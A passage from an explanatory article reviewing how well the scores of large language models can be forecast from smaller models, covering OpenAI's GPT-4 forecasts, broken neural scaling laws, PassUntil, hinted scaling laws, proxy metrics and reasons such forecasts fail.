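| Curve | Power law plus a constant | Power law |
| Forecast distance, in compute | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Error tolerated | Not stated | Not stated |
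| Time of forecast | Shortly after training began | Registered before training ended |

OpenAI calls its loss forecast for GPT-4 highly accurate, but much of the project went into training methods that behave predictably across model sizes. A developer who changes the method between the small runs and the large one can't count on the same accuracy.

For its HumanEval forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. It plots only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Because very low pass rates are hard to measure, OpenAI also limited the analysis to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

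That last restriction limits what we can learn about emergence from the forecast. The analysis could not have included an ability that small models lack entirely. It could have included a problem that a small model solves once in ten thousand attempts, even though that model would score zero on an ordinary test. So the method might work on some abilities that look emergent, but OpenAI doesn't say whether performance on any of the problems was flat at first as models grew. It only hypothesises that the same law holds for all of HumanEval.

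The report mentions no forecast of the figure most readers would look for, GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval. OpenAI instead forecast an average of the logarithms of pass rates, which gives much more weight to low pass rates than an ordinary average does. With pass rates of 90% and 1% on two problems, the ordinary average is 45.5%, while the average logarithm corresponds to 9.5%. There is good reason to sort problems by difficulty, because this reduces the gap within each group.

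### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI's example of an ability that "remain[s] hard to predict" is hindsight neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The right answer is that he should not have taken the bet, because on average he would lose $89.50. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the solved examples in the prompt are all cases where good bets won and bad bets lost. These examples are correct but misleading, because a model can answer them all correctly by looking only at the outcome.

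Hindsight neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy on it fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei counts such curves among the best examples of emergence.

Anyone who had extended the falling line would have been badly wrong, but OpenAI mentions no registered forecast for this task, so it isn't clear that anyone's forecast failed. Four months before OpenAI's report, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already shown that performance on six of the eleven prize tasks rose again in sufficiently large models. A forecaster who knew this could have given a reversal on a prize task roughly even odds, but couldn't have predicted the model size at which it would happen.

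*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest, also reports the opposite reversal, in which performance on some tasks first improved with scale and then declined. It concludes that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. The organisers were looking for tasks with unusual curves, so the frequency of reversals in the contest is weak evidence of how common they are among ordinary tasks.

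OpenAI said that it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the Marin team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The actual loss was lower. That is good news for the developer, but it is still a forecasting error, and judging whether the error was small enough requires a tolerance stated in advance. The forecast also covered only loss, so it does not show how well the team could have predicted particular abilities.

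### Is half the compute ever too little?

Wei contrasts the GPT-4 forecasts with other behaviours that are "not predictable even with 2x less compute", and calls the difference "night and day". He gives no citation or data for the claim about 2x compute. The nearest evidence in his post is that GPT-3's score on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test rises between about 7 and 13 billion parameters, slightly less than a doubling of model size.

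Three-digit addition allows a rough check, because Brown and colleagues published scores for the same two model sizes. A straight line through the first and sixth scores gives 1.0% at 13 billion parameters, but the actual score was 8.4%. The forecast is too low by a factor of eight but by only about seven percentage points, so it would pass with a tolerance of ten points.

Wei's comparison changes the prediction method as well as the behaviour. OpenAI extrapolated loss and the logarithm of pass rates, whereas Mira extended a flat line of accuracies. But a curve like OpenAI's does hardly better on addition, since a power law through minus the logarithm of the same two scores gives 1.2%. This is fair evidence for Wei's claim, although it isn't quite OpenAI's procedure, which averaged logarithms over problems of similar difficulty. The smallest model's score also rests on only three correct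 answers.

Two simple methods, working from about half the compute, fail to predict the start of the rise on this task. Wei would have to show that better methods also fail, including ones that use the loss on the sums, to support "not predictable" without qualification. Elsewhere in the same post, he calls it an open question whether smooth surrogate metrics could predict such scores, which fits the evidence better than his stronger claim.

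### Fitting a bend after it has happened

A more flexible curve can reproduce a rise like GPT-3's once the scores are known. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a family of such curves. On logarithmic axes, these consist of several straight pieces, each a power law, with smooth bends, called breaks, between them. The formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ),

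where y is the error or other measure of performance, x is scale, a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. The first piece has slope −c₀. For each break i, dᵢ is the scale at which it occurs, cᵢ is how much the slope changes there, and fᵢ is how gradual the change is, with small values for sharp bends. Without any breaks, the formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used for loss.

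Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine, which is more than the number of GPT-3 models. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough pieces their formula can fit any smooth curve well, so a good fit to a bend doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. They also define "emergent" and "phase transition" to mean any curve with at least one break, which applies to nearly every plot in their paper, however gentle the bend.

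They test the formula better by fitting it to results at smaller scales and checking it against held-out results at larger ones. In these tests, it extrapolated more accurately than four other formulas on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image tasks. This is evidence that the formula is useful, but it is weaker than a forecast registered in advance, because the results already existed when they did the fitting. In one appendix, they fit the formula to results from seven GPT-3 models and check it against the eighth. They present examples where this works, but say that seven points would be far too few for many other tasks because chance differences between training runs are too large.

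Their most informative experiment shows the formula's limit. They trained small models on four-digit addition with different numbers of training examples, averaging results over more than 1,000 seeds at each number. The curve broke at about 415 examples, but they needed measurements up to at least 720 examples to extrapolate the rest of it accurately. With noise-free simulated data, they still needed points up to the break at 415.

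This follows from the formula. Suppose the slope changes by 2 at a break, and the forecaster has data up to half the scale at which the break occurs. A gradual break, with f = 1, has already lowered the curve by 56% at the largest scale in the data. A sharp break, with f = 0.1, has lowered it by 0.02%, which no realistic experiment could detect. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

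Sharpness makes a forecast harder for someone who extends a single curve. Tomas avoids this because loss per token doesn't bend in his example, even though exact match does. On a task where the loss bends too, as it seems to in LaMDA's transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, he could have as much trouble forecasting as Mira.

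## Which methods have predicted a jump from smaller models?

Several methods have used models that scored close to zero on a task to predict that larger models would score higher. Most of these predictions were for models with only two to five times as much compute as the smaller ones, and in nearly every test the larger model already existed. The longest-range prediction, in a 2026 test on school mathematics, was for a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and its error was about three percentage points. All the methods measure something that differs between small models even while their ordinary scores are flat.

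### Sampling until a small model succeeds

Mira saw only zeros because she gave each model one attempt at each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that draws answers to a question until r of them are right. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, PassUntil can detect abilities that an ordinary test would record as zero.

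The estimate is too high on average because Hu and colleagues stopped sampling after only one or two successes (r = 1 or 2) to save computing time. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2. When r is 1, lower success rates are overestimated by a larger factor, so weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

The formula they fit to these estimates is

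score = exp(−cN^(−α)),

which is the exact-match formula from Schaeffer and colleagues' simple model, with the length of the answer absorbed into c. They fitted it in two ways, once to the average score on a whole test and once to each question separately, averaging afterwards. The separate fits cope better with a test that mixes easy and hard questions. For questions that the small models almost never solved, Hu and colleagues also used the loss on the correct answer.

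The researchers trained two series of models, one on program code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the forecast and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

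| Test | Training text | Actual score | Forecast from whole test | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row, a forecast that Hu and colleagues say they made before training started. Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a row of emojis represents, is the task in the table that researchers usually cite as emergent. Its forecast from separate questions is 19% too high, an error that is tiny in percentage points only because the larger model still fails 99.7% of the time. The forecast covered only the flat part of the curve before the rise.

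PassUntil magnifies the bottom of the curve, so a forecaster can see the early part of a rise that looks sudden on an ordinary axis, but it doesn't make the curve less sharp. The forecast works only if the formula continues to hold, and on some tasks it doesn't. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the solved examples follow an unusual pattern that the model has to pick up from the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit the accelerating curves afterwards, but they concede that they can't yet predict them.

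GPT-3's addition looks like one of these harder cases, because its scores deviate from the formula at around 6.7 billion parameters. Finer measurement alone would probably not have been enough to predict this jump, which is the most famous one.

Hu and colleagues also prove a result that limits Barak's explanation of jumps, in which a task requires many steps to succeed together. If each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more and more slowly relative to the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits overall performance. Requiring many steps can make an ordinary score look abrupt, but it can't produce accelerated emergence. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one becomes dominant as the model grows. A curve built from two such mechanisms fits the data well, though they call their test of the idea superficial.

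### From scale to loss, and from loss to score

Tomas's approach first forecasts loss, then converts that loss into a score. Du and colleagues found that several abilities appeared once training loss fell to about 2.2, and they based a definition of emergence on the relationship between loss and score. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The score stays at chance until the loss falls to a threshold η, then rises as the loss falls further.

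If loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, the ability should appear at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A small error in estimating the gap η − L∞ can greatly change the model size at which a forecaster expects the ability to appear. Overestimating the gap by 10% makes the predicted size 27% too small if α = 0.3 and 61% too small if α = 0.1.

A later experiment supports plotting performance against loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested when small models learn to resume a sequence they have seen before. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but in one setting models of all sizes made the transition at about the same loss, 0.065. In another setting, the smallest model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

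Plotting task performance against pre-training loss puts models of different sizes on one curve, but the curve still bends at a threshold. Du and colleagues identified that threshold from models that had already passed it, so a developer with only small models needs another way to predict task performance from loss.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested how much that matters. They used the Delphi models, whose developers forecast scores in the same two steps, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The first step predicted the models' loss on worked solutions from compute, and the second converted loss into accuracy. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the forecast for the largest was close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The small models' accuracies were all near zero, so the second step had nothing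 to learn from, and Tomas was back in Mira's position.

They then added eleven stronger models from other developers to the second step, as the Delphi team had done. This made the conversion from loss to accuracy reliable, but the forecast could still be poor. The largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of that curve, where a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy. A developer training the strongest model in the world also couldn't use this method, because there would be no stronger models to add.

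Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves considerable error in predicted task performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested S-shaped curves that were given the true loss at every later point in training, so their average error of 3.56 percentage points comes entirely from converting loss into task performance.

### Moving the rise into weaker models

Fine-tuning can reveal the start of a rise in performance before it appears in ordinary tests. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training models further on examples of a task made performance begin to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. With more examples, the rise began in still weaker models.

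They described each curve with two straight lines, one flat and one rising:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, B is the flat level, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise starts. They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D through

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

To forecast the few-shot case, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five. They have evidence that this step works but no theory to explain it.

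The test used OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to copies of the smallest model, saved at different points in its training, and forecast where the rise would start in the two larger ones. They made forecasts for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the loss at which the rise actually started, the tolerance they had chosen.

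To see how early they could have made the forecasts, Snell and colleagues removed the later checkpoints of the small model. The forecasts still succeeded with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast failed, although forecasts using slightly more and slightly less compute succeeded. Snell and colleagues say their range falls far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, though OpenAI had left out problems that small models never solved.

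A tolerance of 0.1 in loss also allows a large error in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve the hard programming problems in the APPS benchmark at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They converted this to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If a 0.15 drop in loss corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large, an error of 0.1 could put the start of the rise at more than twice the correct size. The three existing LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems, so the forecast came before any model had shown the rise, but Snell and colleagues had no larger model to check it with.

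Fine-tuning shifts the bend in their curves but doesn't smooth it out. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the bend remains when they score the models by the probability of the correct answer. The method predicts only where the rise begins, not how high the score will go.

### Borrowing from other model families

A developer whose small models all score at chance may still learn from other developers' larger models, as Ruan and colleagues did by pooling public model families. They used the method to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take many actions to complete, from its scores on simpler tests. They also forecast how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning.

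Ruan and colleagues studied tasks that had already shown jumps, so these tests used past results. Pooling data across model families helps most with an ability that another family has begun to show. It helps much less with an ability that no public model has, which is the situation at the frontier. Predicting a rise this way doesn't make it less sharp.

### Giving small models part of the solution

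Van Adrichem and colleagues make a test gradually easier to get useful scores from models that otherwise fail all of it. They call the result a hinted scaling law. In effect, they measure how much help each small model needs and then forecast the size at which a model will need none.

Suppose that Mira's small models score about zero on a set of questions unless she gives them a hint, which is part of a worked solution. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP gets half the questions right when it sees 90% of the solution, and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP needs only 70%. If each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the hint needed by the same 20 percentage points, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP should need only 10%. To forecast that model's score with no hint, Mira uses the small models to estimate the effect of removing the last 10%. If the 10²⁰ model's score drops from 50% to 27% when its hint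 shrinks from 70% to 60% of the solution, she forecasts 27% for the large model.

The real method fits all the compute levels and hint levels together:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of compute or of model size, H is the amount of hint, and σ is a standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A and B are the highest and lowest levels of the curve, and F is a floor for models that are effectively guessing. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ is the exchange rate between scale and hints. In Mira's case, it was 20 points per tenfold increase in scale. The formula assumes that this rate is the same everywhere above the floor.

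Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three kinds of hint. The first shows the opening part of a worked solution, without the final answer. The second shows the whole solution with some words masked at random. The third leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a stronger "teacher" model's next-token scores to those of the model under test. The scores are added at each token in proportion to H, so the teacher influences the answer more as H increases.

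The teacher, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the solution in its prompt, gave the best results on Delphi. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when they saw the complete solution without its final answer, so they were too weak to make much use of written hints.

This version used models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of the model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual accuracy, 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to the same models' scores without hints, was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute. Across nine choices of how many small models to include, the forecasts with hints had an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models with 0.03% of the target's compute.

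The researchers trained extra Delphi models so that every compute level below the largest had three seeds, and they added two new levels. When they used only the original single runs, the average prediction error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A developer who wants to forecast a jump may therefore gain more from repeating small runs than from adding one larger run.

They also tested the written hints on families of finished chat models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma), using AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. They averaged the forecasts from the two kinds of written hint. On Delphi, long-range forecasts from one kind were too low and those from the other were too high, so the average may succeed partly because such errors cancel.

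In 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi, the average of the two was closer than the ordinary curve 17 times. Its median error across all families and tests in the main comparison was 4.3 points, against 21 for the ordinary curve. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

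Beating a curve fitted to near-zero scores is easy, since almost any curve will fit them. Written hints also beat a stronger baseline, an approach closer to PassUntil that counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This approach generally improved on the ordinary curve, but the computation it needs grows quickly when successes are very rare.

In one control experiment, the hint gives the final answer to half the questions. Every model that would otherwise score zero then scores 50%, so the scores still don't distinguish these models. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such hints add no information to the original scores. A useful hint has to leave part of the problem for the model to solve, so that better models benefit more from it.

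All of these forecasts were made after the large models already existed, and the researchers chose the form of their curve after studying how scores varied across whole families, including the largest models. They also left out of the main comparison any family in which every model scored zero on the original test, because they considered it trivial to predict. It is trivial only in hindsight, since a forecaster who sees only the small models doesn't know whether the next one will succeed and could wrongly predict a jump.

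Using hints does not change the original curve. On GSM8K, the Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the one at 10²³ scored 25.9%, so the curve would have looked flat from the small models alone. The rise may not have been very steep, though. If it was spread evenly from 10²¹ FLOP upwards, it was about 3.6 points per doubling of compute, compared with at least 19 for GPT-3 on addition. The method has predicted a rise from near zero across a very large range of compute, but it has not yet been tested on a rise as abrupt as GPT-3's.

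It also needs correct worked solutions, and the teacher must divide text into the same tokens as the models it helps. Van Adrichem and colleagues got poor forecasts when they used a Qwen or Gemma model as the teacher for its own family, partly because the teachers tended to mention the hint in their answers. For tasks that require many actions, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they haven't tried it.

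### Watching a model read an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise good steps when it reads them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model a complete solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and compare the model's prediction at each token with the expert's token. They record, for example, whether that token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They average each of ten such measures under eight weightings, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to points of uncertainty. This produces 80 proxy metrics for the score without the model having to write anything.

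Loss on the expert's solution is one of these measures, and it sometimes predicts poorly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used loss on worked solutions to rank seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, and did no better than chance. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six difficult tests. A learned combination of their proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Patel and colleagues' models differed much more in ability, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

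These rankings describe existing models. To forecast across scale, Patel and colleagues used very small models to predict which of 25 sets of training text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Their best proxy put more than 85% of the pairs of these sets in the right order, using about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. It predicts which text is better for training, but not what score the larger model will get.

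To test predictions of scores, they followed a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests over the first 80,000 training steps, then used the fit to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error was 2.4 percentage points when they predicted from a proxy, 5.9 from loss on web text and 5.5 from training compute.

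The proxy's record is more mixed than the average suggests, since it was the best predictor on only five of the ten tests. On MMLU its error was 0.1 points, compared with 3.6 for loss and 5.8 for compute. But on the easier half of ARC, a school science test, the proxy was off by 4.9 points and loss by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the proxy was off by 6.9 points, while compute was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues call the proxy's results comparable even where another predictor was more accurate, but that description is too favorable for these two science tests.

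The comparison also covers only one of the two steps. It fits accuracy as a function of the proxy, so a developer partway through training would still need to predict the proxy's final value. Patel and colleagues tested that step separately on six harder reasoning tests, fitting a power law to the proxy's path. Over about four times the compute, the average error was 3% of the range the proxy covered during training.

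Patel and colleagues have not shown that the proxies can forecast a jump. They did not forecast accuracy on the hard tests, although the proxies improved smoothly there during training. They did forecast accuracy on the easier tests, but a smooth curve already fitted the early scores well. All these forecasts were for later points in the same training run, and Patel and colleagues say it is unknown whether the same regularity holds across model sizes. Berti and colleagues describe a related idea from 2024, which uses simpler tasks as substitutes for the emergent one. It also requires evidence that the relation between the substitutes and the emergent task will hold at larger scale.

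### Learning from thousands of other curves

Each formula so far assumes one shape of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with NeuNeu, a network that learns from past training runs how scores usually develop. Its training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks, which gives 9,504 curves.

NeuNeu predicts a new model's scores for the rest of its training run from its scores during the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The developer must therefore already have started training the model. Forecasts from smaller models alone, such as those from hints or PassUntil, can help the developer decide whether to start.

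NeuNeu's average error stayed fairly close to 1.99 points on unfamiliar models. The tests included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, twelve times the largest size in NeuNeu's training data, and a model with a different kind of architecture. The errors of S-shaped curves and broken neural scaling laws were about four times as large on these models as on new seeds of familiar models. On 13 tasks excluded from its training, NeuNeu had a lower error than S-shaped curves fitted to those tasks.

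About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curves came from learning how scores usually progress, and the remaining 10% came from the individual token probabilities. Average loss did not improve the forecasts once the network had the earlier scores, which is further evidence that the second step of a two-step forecast loses information.

NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast, so readers know in advance what would count as a miss. Its 80% ranges, which should contain the true score 80% of the time, did so 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

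These results don't show that NeuNeu can foresee a jump. Scores on ten of the tests didn't move very far. Always predicting the average score from NeuNeu's training data would have been off by only 5.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for NeuNeu. All 66 tasks are also multiple choice, so the results don't cover tasks like addition, where a model has to write the answer itself.

A network trained on many curves could, in principle, learn that a flat stretch on a certain kind of task usually ends in a rise. A formula fitted only to that flat stretch could not learn this. However, average error is a poor test of whether a network can predict such rises, because if one curve in fifty jumped by 40 points, missing every jump would add only 0.8 points to the average.

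## How often do forecasts from small models fail, and why?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks and found that performance closely followed a simple law on only 18 of them, or 39%. This figure counts good fits to results that researchers already had, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. Studies that test forecasts usually report the size of the errors, so the share of forecasts that succeed depends on how much error one accepts.

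### What counts as regular

Lourie and colleagues trained no models for this count. They used results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of various sizes on several large collections of text. The simple law is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts a validation text, meaning text kept out of training so that researchers can measure loss on it. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c for each task. A plot of y against exp(c·x) is then a straight line, which is easy to extend to better models.

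The other 28 tasks had irregular curves, which Lourie and colleagues sort into five kinds. The last column of the table is inferred from the shapes and isn't one of their findings.

| Kind of curve | What the score does as loss falls | Can a forecaster extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse | Yes, if the decline is steady |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Not past a turn that is still to come |
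| Noisy | Improves, with a lot of scatter | Roughly |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction | Only by predicting no change |
| Breakthrough | Follows an S-shaped curve | With difficulty, before the rise begins |

The 39% figure may understate how often forecasts succeed. This standard counts a steadily falling score as irregular, but a forecast that extends the decline may be exactly right. If every model guesses on a task, a forecast of chance performance will be correct as long as larger models also guess.

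The figure may also be too high, because Lourie and colleagues judged each law by its fit to all the models together. A law that fits ten models well might have predicted the two largest badly if it had been fitted only to the other eight. They also set no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might have counted a few more or fewer tasks.

Gadre and colleagues found, as Owen had with BIG-Bench, that the average over many tasks was easier to predict than individual tasks. This makes sense because a score five points above its trend and another five points below it cancel out. But claims of emergence are about individual tasks, so a good forecast of the average does little to settle them.

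### When the choice of test changes the trend

Researchers compare models trained on different texts by measuring their loss on a common validation text, because each model's training loss is measured on different material. The choice of validation text can change which training text looks better.

Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large text collections. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, both groups of models followed the same law relating loss to score when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models looked much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did at a given loss on code.

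The HellaSwag result would make sense if models learned more about code from RedPajama than from C4. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 50% and have a loss of 3.0 on web text, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.5 on code and the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.5. The two models share the same point on a plot of score against web text loss, but the C4 model looks better on a plot of score against code loss, because a RedPajama model with a code loss of 2.5 would score much lower than 50%.

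The change affects comparisons between training texts, so it matters when someone uses small models to choose a training text. Someone who trains small and large models on the same text can mostly ignore it.

The details of the test can also change the shape of a curve. Ten of the tasks appear in work by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. To plot both sets of results on the same axes, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 saved copies of these models. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in the results from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean law in those from Magnusson and colleagues. The two teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

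On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the models from Magnusson and colleagues showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues attributed this to the models' narrow range of losses, since a trend was easier to see in the other set of models, which covered a wider range. A regular curve can therefore look trendless if the models' losses are too similar.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Lourie and colleagues left out a test of social reasoning because the version of the testing software that Gadre and colleagues had used contained wrong answers in its answer key. Such errors could easily make a plot look as if an ability doesn't improve with scale.

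Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases. They also say that the unreliability reflects current practice and that better methods may overcome it.

### How the tolerated error changes the success rate

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports the average error of several forecasting methods on ten common benchmarks, so one can calculate success rates for different tolerances. The forecasts cover the last 80% of training runs. The table shows the number of benchmarks on which each method's average error stayed within the tolerance. The simplest method always predicts the average accuracy from earlier runs.

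| Average error allowed, in points | Average of earlier runs | S-shaped curves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The failure rate reported for S-shaped curves could be 80% of benchmarks or 10% for the same forecasts, depending on how much error is tolerated. A tolerance of five points isn't very demanding, though, since the simplest method meets it on four benchmarks without using any data from the new model.

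Forecasts for BoolQ fail at every tolerance in the table, with an average error of 6.5 points for the S-shaped curves and 5.3 for the network. The network learned from the same series of models in which Lourie and colleagues saw no trend on BoolQ, so there may have been little for it to learn about that task.

### The probability of the wrong answers

A forecast of a model's multiple-choice score can fail even if it predicts the probability of the correct answer perfectly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and eight co-authors trace this problem through the steps that produce a score.

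The model first gives each option a probability out of everything it could write next. The tester then divides each probability by the total for all the options, so that the results add up to 100%. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

The following table uses invented numbers for two models that answer the same question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 6% | 6% |
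| Probabilities of the wrong options | 3%, 2%, 1% | 9%, 3%, 2% |
| Total for all four options | 12% | 20% |
| Loss on the correct option | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 50% | 30% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Answer | Correct | Wrong |

If every question followed this pattern, Model A would score 100% and Model B would score 0%, even though they have the same loss on the correct answers. No formula could therefore predict both models' accuracy from this loss alone.

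The same problem can occur within a single model family as its models grow. If the next size up from Model A gives the correct option a probability of 12% and the strongest wrong option 13%, its loss on the correct option falls from 2.81 to 2.12, but its answer is now wrong. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising what an answer could look like as well as which answer is right.

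The researchers measured the effect of each step in five model families and on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. They mainly used rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises with every increase in compute. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the ARC science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. The share fell to about 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further. Across benchmarks, families and ways of summarising the correlations, the scores kept this order from strongest to weakest correlation in at least 82% of cases.

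Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If the smallest of eight models gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, accuracy never falls as the models get larger, but the rank correlation is only 0.58. This can't explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, because the scores on both sides of it are continuous.

Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of those options is competing with the correct one. They may be right, but their correlations are for individual questions, and accuracy over a thousand questions could be much smoother than accuracy on one. They also had every model's scores from the start and made no forecasts from the smaller ones. They give a good reason to expect forecasting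 errors on these tests, but they don't show how large the errors are.

One remedy is to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. The researchers think this may be possible but leave it for future work. It looks difficult, because models can give the correct option the same probability and still differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they give the wrong ones. The mechanism can't explain why GPT-3's addition was hard to forecast, since a model that writes out a sum doesn't choose from a list of options.

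### Badly tuned small models

Forecasts that predict loss and then convert it into a score can also fail at the first step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models give unreliable scaling laws mainly because developers don't tune them enough. Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each adjustment.

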